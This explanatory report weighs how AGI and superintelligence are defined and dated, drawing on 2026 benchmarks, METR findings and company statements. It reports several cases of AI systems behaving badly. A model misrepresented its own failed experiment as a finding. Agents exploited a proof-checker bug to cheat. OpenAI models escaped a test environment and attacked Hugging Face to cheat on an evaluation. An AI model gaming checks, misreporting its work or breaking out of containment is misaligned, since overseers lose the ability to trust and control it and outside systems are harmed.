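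On this one task, Claude may have met the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and the hypothesis had been unsolved for 167 years. But 30,000 coordinated number theorists have never spent a decade on it, so nobody knows whether they would have failed. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without help from AI, which others are still checking, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, a single person was able to solve the problem.

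Claude did not work alone either. Alpöge wrote in the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had brought the work to the right starting point by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His guidance counts against the system under the human obsolescence test, because a person was still contributing.

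Results on ordinary office work are much weaker. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do regularly. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a checklist of what Epoch expects from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

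In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too crowded to read easily.

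A model that scores 65% may have satisfied the easier items, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Newer models did no better against the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met it on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

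The absence of a single pass is limited evidence, for two reasons. First, Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and any test that drops the tasks AI can do will tend to show AI failing. Second, the work is held to the standard of a specialist research organisation, and the median person would presumably fail these tasks too. The results are evidence against a claim that AI matches skilled professionals, but they are little evidence of whether it matches the median person.

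The unevenness also appears within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that coding agents at the company succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting the training, and 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models.

Understanding AI offered two interpretations of the Riemann proof. The proof may be a sign that AI is close to the superintelligence Bostrom warned about, or the skill behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In the second case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. For the models of 2026, the results from Epoch and OpenAI fit the second interpretation better, though the models' performance is uneven even in programming, which should be one of AI's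 best fields.

### Averages and minimums

Judging whether a system with uneven abilities is at the human level requires combining its results into one verdict. Suppose a test covers five abilities, and a person scores 100 on each while a machine scores 300, 200, 200, 100 and 20.

- The machine's ordinary average is 164, well above the person's.
- It equals or beats the person on four abilities out of five, so it is at least at the human level on "most" of them.
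- Its harmonic mean, a kind of average that gives low scores more influence, is 68, well below the person's.
- Its minimum is 20, a fifth of the person's.

The first three are all reasonable ways to summarise a set of scores, and two of them put the machine at or above the human level while the other puts it below. The ordinary average, the harmonic mean and the minimum belong to one family, which mathematicians call generalised means:

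$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) used this family of means to re-examine a test based on a psychological theory of human abilities. With the same test results, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 58% by ordinary average and 24% when the calculation included a range of stricter means.

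*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes rating a system almost entirely by its weakest results. It divides tasks into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes the system's worst result in each. To reach a given level, the system must pass a threshold in every family.

Company definitions contain similar rules, usually in a single word. The Charter and the definition of AGI by Genewein and colleagues use "most", which is a rule based on counting tasks and allows a system to fail at a large minority of them. Hassabis uses "all", which sets a minimum without exceptions, while the definition of ASI uses "virtually all", which sets a minimum with a few exceptions. Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is closer to Hassabis's rule because it lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

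The right rule depends on why someone wants to know. An employer considering replacing a worker needs the minimum, because one failed step can spoil the whole job, as happened in Epoch's pilot experiment. People who worry about misuse have more reason to look at the maximum, because a system that is superhuman at breaking into computers is dangerous even if it is bad at other tasks. Pachocki gave the same reason for not waiting until AI matches every human ability.

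With those rules in mind, the definitions give these verdicts on the best public systems of late 2026:

| Definition | Do the systems meet it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Disputed | Which tasks make up "most" |
| AGI, Wu | Yes, on a loose reading | He gives no threshold |
| Competent AGI, 2023 levels | Borderline | Skilled work outside mathematics and programming |
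| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | No | Most paid work, done with high autonomy |
| AGI, Hassabis | No | Every human ability counts |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | No | They have some of his six properties but not all |
| AGI and ASI, Son | Nobody can tell | His multiples have no unit |
| Superintelligence, OpenAI, April 2026 | No, unless one field is enough | People with AI still do better at much ordinary work |
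| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | No | Virtually all tasks count |
| "Superintelligence" in a single field | Yes, in mathematics | The definition drops breadth |

The dispute in the first row is about generality. The median adult writes less well than these models, knows less law and medicine, and cannot program, so a simple count of cognitive tasks probably puts the models ahead. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless write that current models are "not yet general enough", citing weaknesses in learning after training, in very long tasks and in reliable planning. In a simple count, each of these is one item among hundreds, but people rely on all three in almost everything they do, so giving them more weight could reverse the result.

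Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, used a stricter comparison group in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defining AGI as an AI that can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, and it wrote six working games at the first attempt, though he could find no public instructions for the device. He also told it to start a business. It considered 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to find equipment sales leads. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

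Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. The Charter's definition includes all of these when they are paid work. Even for research done on a computer, OpenAI estimated that its own agents finished only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

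## How AGI is expected to lead to superintelligence

Many company leaders expect AI to become far more capable than people, but few explain how. Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed account. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one can help the others. The paper also lists seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, and leaves open how large each one is.

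### More computing power

On this route, developers scale up their current methods by training larger models on more data with more chips and letting the finished models compute for longer before answering. They hope this will make the models more intelligent.

Genewein and colleagues measure the input as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade:

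- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year.
- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware.

The three multiply together:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Genewein and colleagues round this down to a factor of 10 a year, which would compound to 1,000 after three years and 10 billion after ten. For every copy of an AI that a company can run today, it could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

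Small changes in the yearly factors make a large difference over three years. If spending stayed level, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 91-fold over three years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a higher estimate that the paper also cites, it would grow more than 11,000-fold over three years.

Spending growth is probably the hardest of the three trends to sustain. If spending grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a company that spends $20 billion on hardware now must spend more than $300 billion three years later, and enough chips and electricity must be available. Genewein and colleagues list the growing demand for money and natural resources as a friction. This friction matters less if AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion.

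Another friction on this route is the "data wall". Models grow faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and the paper cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers can generate more data with AI, but models trained naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. Simulations, and answers that a model has spent a long time improving, may be better sources.

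### Why a thousandfold input need not give a thousandfold ability

How much an increase in effective compute improves ability depends on how strongly returns diminish. If each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount of ability, a thousandfold increase adds only three times that amount, and progress is slow and steady even when effective compute grows explosively. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows explosively too. Genewein and colleagues think that either case, or anything in between, could be true.

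The best-studied relation is between computing power and a model's error in predicting data. It approximately follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the error by about the same factor. If that factor were 0.9, a thousandfold increase would reduce the error to about 73% of its original value (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The power law does not predict how much this would improve the model's ability to run a company or do physics.

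Chess shows why returns can diminish so sharply. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examined every possibility would need roughly 900 times the computing power to look ahead by one more move on each side. Strong chess programs instead have good rules for deciding which possibilities to ignore, and those rules come from better algorithms.

### New kinds of algorithm

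This route relies on ideas, which are expected to produce a system that needs less data or energy, or that can do something existing models cannot, such as learn continually after release. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement among researchers that current methods will not reach even human-level AGI without additions of this kind. They treat a complete change of approach, such as a switch to hardware that imitates nerve cells, as a separate case that is nearly impossible to forecast.

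Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, fits here, because he doubts that existing methods can match human learning and is looking for a better learner.

One friction is that large neural networks may be the wrong foundation, with no replacement ready. Another is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of co-author Alexander Lerchner. Models learn from text and images in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover such basic concepts. A model trained on a vast amount of text from before Newton, without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation, would probably never reach general relativity.

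If he is right, a single AI could far exceed people in speed and memory but remain confined to human ideas. To go beyond them, it would have to form concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, only as fast as physical experiments allow. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle whether an AI can do this, because mathematicians had already posed the question and spent 167 years developing concepts around it.

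### Collectives of AI agents

The third route organises a large number of AGIs into something like a company or a market. Even if individual models stopped at the human level, an increase in effective compute would make it possible to run more of them. The group is meant to solve problems that no member could solve alone, as a research institute does with human scientists.

Groups of AI agents would have some advantages over groups of humans. A company can copy a trained agent in moments, with everything it has learned. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at a time. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee at once.

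Masayoshi Son's ASI models that work together like neurons and Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" are both examples of this route, in which many models work as a group. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things, but a million copies of one model may share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such a group would gain beyond getting more work done.

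The paper's "evaluation problem" also affects collectives of agents. Agents improve by pursuing a score, and if an automatic checker awards it, they may find ways to satisfy the checker without doing the work. In a case study described by Genewein and colleagues, agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. People could have caught this cheat by reading the problems, but they may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones when AI works above the human level.

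### AI that improves AI

On the fourth route, recursive self-improvement, AI does part of the work of AI research. The result should be a better AI, which does more of the work on the next one. This is the modern form of Good's argument about machines that design machines, except that it can begin before AI surpasses people. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways for it to happen:

- AI writes better code for its successors or designs better chips.
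- AI produces data that its successors learn from. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, with its design unchanged.
- AI agents specialise, which saves resources, and the group uses the savings to grow and specialise further.

Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that scientists already described themselves as two or three times more productive with AI. He accepted that this was different from an AI rewriting its own code without help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By so broad a definition, recursive self-improvement is decades old, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers, though a loop that needs little human work would be new.

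In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki wrote that internal results, which he did not publish, gave him "a strong expectation" that the recent pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. In his account, computing power drives progress, and researchers find new algorithms largely because they have bigger computers to experiment on. He therefore sees automated research as a more dramatic way to turn computing power into intelligence, and he expects AI to improve the computers as well.

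Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but had judged self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. He said the hard part was keeping people involved in the process, and he did not conclude that the whole field should speed up.

People were still deeply involved in research at OpenAI that September. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its researchers' agents put in 3.1 working days for every human working day. But high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

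The same publication gives an example of deliberate slowdown, which could affect every route. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put extra restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power they used for this training fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. Restricting one kind of model may therefore redirect research more than it slows it.

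### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Self-improvement matters so much to forecasts because it could change the shape of growth as well as its speed. In exponential growth, a quantity $x$ grows at a rate proportional to its size, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises faster than the size. A simple version of each is:

$$\text{exponential: } \frac{dx}{dt} = kx \qquad\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } \frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2$$

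Here $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. Suppose AI ability starts at 1 and first doubles after one year in both cases. Under the hyperbolic rule, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three months, then six weeks.

| Years from the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 3.7 | 16 |
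| 2 | 4 | No finite value |

The doubling times add up to two years, so the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world at some stage, and growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve. The dispute is over whether growth flattens soon after AI reaches the human level or only far above it.

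Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), who objects that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. The early rows of the table are easy to believe, since a new tool often speeds up work on the next one. But for hyperbolic growth to continue, the feedback must keep shortening the doubling time while researchers use up the easier ideas and run into limits that extra intelligence does not remove.

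The objection has some historical support. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the constant rate known as Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues expect AI research to get harder in the same way and list this among their seven frictions.

They reply that AI changes the supply of researchers. Training 18 times as many people takes decades, but a company that already had artificial researchers could run 18 times as many copies. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it could do so at the same cost after little more than a year. They conclude that once AI can do research, the growing difficulty of that research may slow progress only slightly.

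This is a good reply to the claim that progress must soon slow down, but a weaker defence of hyperbolic growth. Artificial researchers also need to run experiments, and running more researchers leaves less computing power for each experiment. Training runs take time, and building new chip factories takes longer. Thorstad's objection can still hold even if AI research becomes several times faster.

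### What intelligence cannot hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejected the idea that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within days. He argued that biological experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, and greater intelligence would not supply it. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits hold back many changes that are technically possible.

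This seems to put Amodei at odds with Pachocki, but he has a similar view of AI research itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He wrote that this feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month" and that a model might autonomously build the next one within a year or two.

The two positions are compatible because most AI research is done on computers, where few of Amodei's limits apply in full. Researchers can test a new training method without waiting for mice to age or for a regulator to approve a drug. If both essays are right, AI could become far more intelligent than people some years before it cures many diseases. Anyone who judged AI by its effects on medicine or the economy would then recognise superintelligence late.

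### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to measuring the feedback loop directly. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

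In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company as a whole would not necessarily have sped up twelvefold. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and the other 45% took as long as before, all the work together would take about half as long. Most of that time would go to the 45%, so further improvements in AI would have a large effect only if they sped up that part.

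Tom Davidson, who has built growth models of automated AI research, drew two separate conclusions from METR's findings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He split the loop into three steps:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour. The evidence here was stronger than he had expected.
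2. More labour produces more research in total. Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views. The shortage could still come later.
3. More research produces better AI. Recent progress had come a little more easily than he had thought, partly because of gains from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

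He partly answers Thorstad, since his reasoning rests on an observed speed-up. But a single doubling of the pace is also consistent with ordinary exponential growth at the new rate. Evidence for hyperbolic growth would be a series of speed-ups, each arriving sooner than the last.

Outsiders also have to take much of the result on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, Infobae reports. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it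 hard to say by how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Longer tasks

METR also measures public models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long each task takes skilled people, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of that time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

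*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows at nearly the same rate, but this does not show that ability is proportional to compute, because a task that takes a person ten times as long is not ten times as difficult in any general sense.

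The tasks also differ from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin pointed out that a computer could score every task in METR's earlier set, that no task involved other agents, and that mistakes carried a penalty in only a few. The November update added more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

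OpenAI's records of real research suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's 27 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, and the company put their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 35%, up from 13% in March. These figures would put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at no more than about four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. But OpenAI's figures also rose quickly, so they cast more doubt on the level of METR's estimate than on its upward trend.

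METR's time horizon stops working as a measure above the human level. The measure requires a human completion time for each task, either recorded or estimated, and a task that no person could do has none.

### Better experiments

Research also requires judgement about which experiments to run, and a model with good judgement would ease any shortage of computing power for experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models' judgement on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. Sherburn compared each model's attempt at a problem with the best attempt at the same problem by any of the 24 human experts who took part.

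Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times, it would need about 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 23. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Measured by final scores, the models' performance did not speed up in the same way and kept doubling about every 14.6 months. They had become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the best result they could reach was improving at the old pace. The best result matters more for the step to superintelligence, since a machine that only repeats expert work with fewer experiments does not exceed expert ability.

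Sherburn also gave the models their problems, and choosing a problem may be harder for them than solving one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and scored over 90,000 of them by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. The models found the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Because the scores measured agreement with human researchers, a model with a better idea than anyone in the field would have scored badly.

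## When AGI and superintelligence are said to arrive

Some company leaders say AGI has already arrived. Others expect it in a few years, around when the first group expects superintelligence. They often use these terms for different systems, so a date means little unless the speaker defines them.

### Leaders who say AGI is here

On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, Altman proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that he described a "fuzzy period" in which more and more people think somebody has built AGI. He also said "we never defined that", although OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter.

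He suggested that a system would count as superintelligent when it could do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. OpenAI's April 2026 definition kept the comparison with people assisted by AI but left out the three jobs.

The jobs make the test broader, because a system that proved theorems but misjudged people would do badly at all of them. Altman's version therefore brings back the wisdom and social skills that Bostrom required in 1998. The test would be hard to carry out. No country will soon appoint an AI as president, and one good year under an AI chief executive would prove little, because a company's results also depend on its staff, its market and luck. Running a laboratory is the most practical test, since a company could give an AI and several human directors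 similar budgets and compare what their laboratories discover.

Altman did not stick to his proposal that AGI had already gone by. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that it felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). He may have had a more demanding definition of AGI in mind the second time. Around the start of 2025 he had told Bloomberg that AGI "has become a very sloppy term", as Kahn (2026) recalled in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*.

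In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI". He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion within five to twenty years. Huang thought it already could, and pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep that value. According to R&D World, he had in mind an app that goes viral and then "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

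A program could meet Fridman's definition of AGI with one lucky product. Meeting it would be weak evidence of general ability, because most people never start a billion-dollar company and a program might do so with a narrow set of skills.

On 6 September, Huang again declared that AGI had arrived, this time crediting OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that it was his third such declaration by Fortune's count and that he did not mention the billion-dollar test. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that AI's ability to pass the test was "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, built such a business. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI; OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia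 chips.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, changed his view over a few months. In the spring of 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models could go, and that they would reach AGI. R&D World quotes him as saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

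When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Astra does not clearly meet the standard Brockman set in the spring. In Epoch AI's demanding test of office work, it produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted from an employee. OpenAI's own agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted in October.

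### Growth and interest rates as evidence

In February 2025, long before Astra, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on Patel's podcast that it was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves. The "real benchmark" he proposed instead was 10% annual growth in the world economy, according to Tangermann's *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*.

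The world economy would double in a little over seven years at 10% annual growth, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is closer to its recent pace. No company could produce 10% growth by adjusting a test. But growth lags behind technology, because factories, laws and habits change slowly. A machine could meet Hassabis's definition of AGI years before its effects appeared in the growth figures.

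Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for an earlier signal in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Investors who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so expected growth of around 10% would mean real rates near 10%.

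Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and that Halperin attributes part of the rise to large technology companies' spending on AI. Rates are still far below what Halperin would expect before an economic explosion. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this would suggest the releases have disappointed investors on average. Or investors may have bought government bonds because the new models frightened them, which would also lower yields.

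Interest rates are useful evidence that investors, who would lose money by ignoring AGI, do not yet expect it to transform the economy. Investors can be wrong, though, and interest rates cannot show whether a particular model is an AGI.

According to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI matters) in November 2026 when it comes to how AI might change the economy and politics. This fits his earlier position, as he had always wanted to judge AI by its economic effects.

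### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Brockman's claim drew attention to ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, so the test measures how quickly a system learns something new.

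ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers.

| | Shared harness | OpenAI's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between requests | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's hidden reasoning, in condensed form when it gets long |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
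| Cost of that run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

The shared harness is the fairer way to compare models because it runs every developer's model under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the much-repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model mixed the two setups. With the shared harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

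OpenAI's setup has some merit for comparing models with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move and have to continue from written notes. OpenAI argued in July that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model, so a generic one does not reflect normal use. ARC Prize accepts both setups as ways to answer different questions, but believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the shared harness.

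ARC Prize also compared how many moves each player needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human standard for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished it. With OpenAI's setup, Astra needed fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels. The standard is somewhat harder to beat than the performance of the whole group because it excludes everyone who gave up on a level.

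On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His organisation, however, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers only one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general".

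Another result supports their caution. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its broad Intelligence Index, the same score as the model Astra replaced. Astra had learned to master unfamiliar games, but its average across that wider set of tasks had not improved. Even taken at face value, the 99.9% result shows human-level learning in only one kind of environment.

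Within three months, the test also no longer distinguished between the leading models. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it probably gives the scores from developers' own setups.

Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage prefer a list of ten achievements. According to Roytburg, the list is meant to illustrate what a well-educated adult can do, and includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Astra's results are directly relevant to the video game task. Writing such a screenplay, however, is far beyond almost every well-educated adult. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes the standard as the performance of the best human experts, which fits the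 screenplay better and would make the list nearly as demanding as Hassabis's definition of AGI.

### The "singularity" of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A few days later, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk wrote much the same on X in response to a post about recent advances.

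Neither man gave a date for AGI or superintelligence with this remark. Vinge's singularity required machines more intelligent than people, but Altman uses the term for a gradual process during which daily life looks normal. His singularity can therefore begin before superintelligence exists.

Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group replied that the models had not set their own goals or sustained themselves. They were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed careless isolation of the test environment. The incident was a serious failure of control, but a system can exploit a badly secured network without exceeding people in general ability.

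The neuroscientist Anil Seth raised a broader objection, Live Science reports. From any point on an exponential curve, the rise ahead looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. If a quantity doubles every year, the latest doubling always adds as much as all the growth before it. Every year therefore looks like the turning point, so that impression is not evidence that this year is special. Seth thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

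### Altman's dates for superintelligence

Altman has estimated when superintelligence will arrive several times, and his forecast has changed. In the first estimate, *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, noted that this could cover a wide range, since 2,000 days is about 5.5 years and 5,000 is nearly 14. A year later, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), Altman expected "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030.

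At the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI might be "a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. As evidence, he told journalists that an OpenAI model had solved seven of ten research-level mathematics problems with no published proof. In the speech, he also said, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration," according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026).

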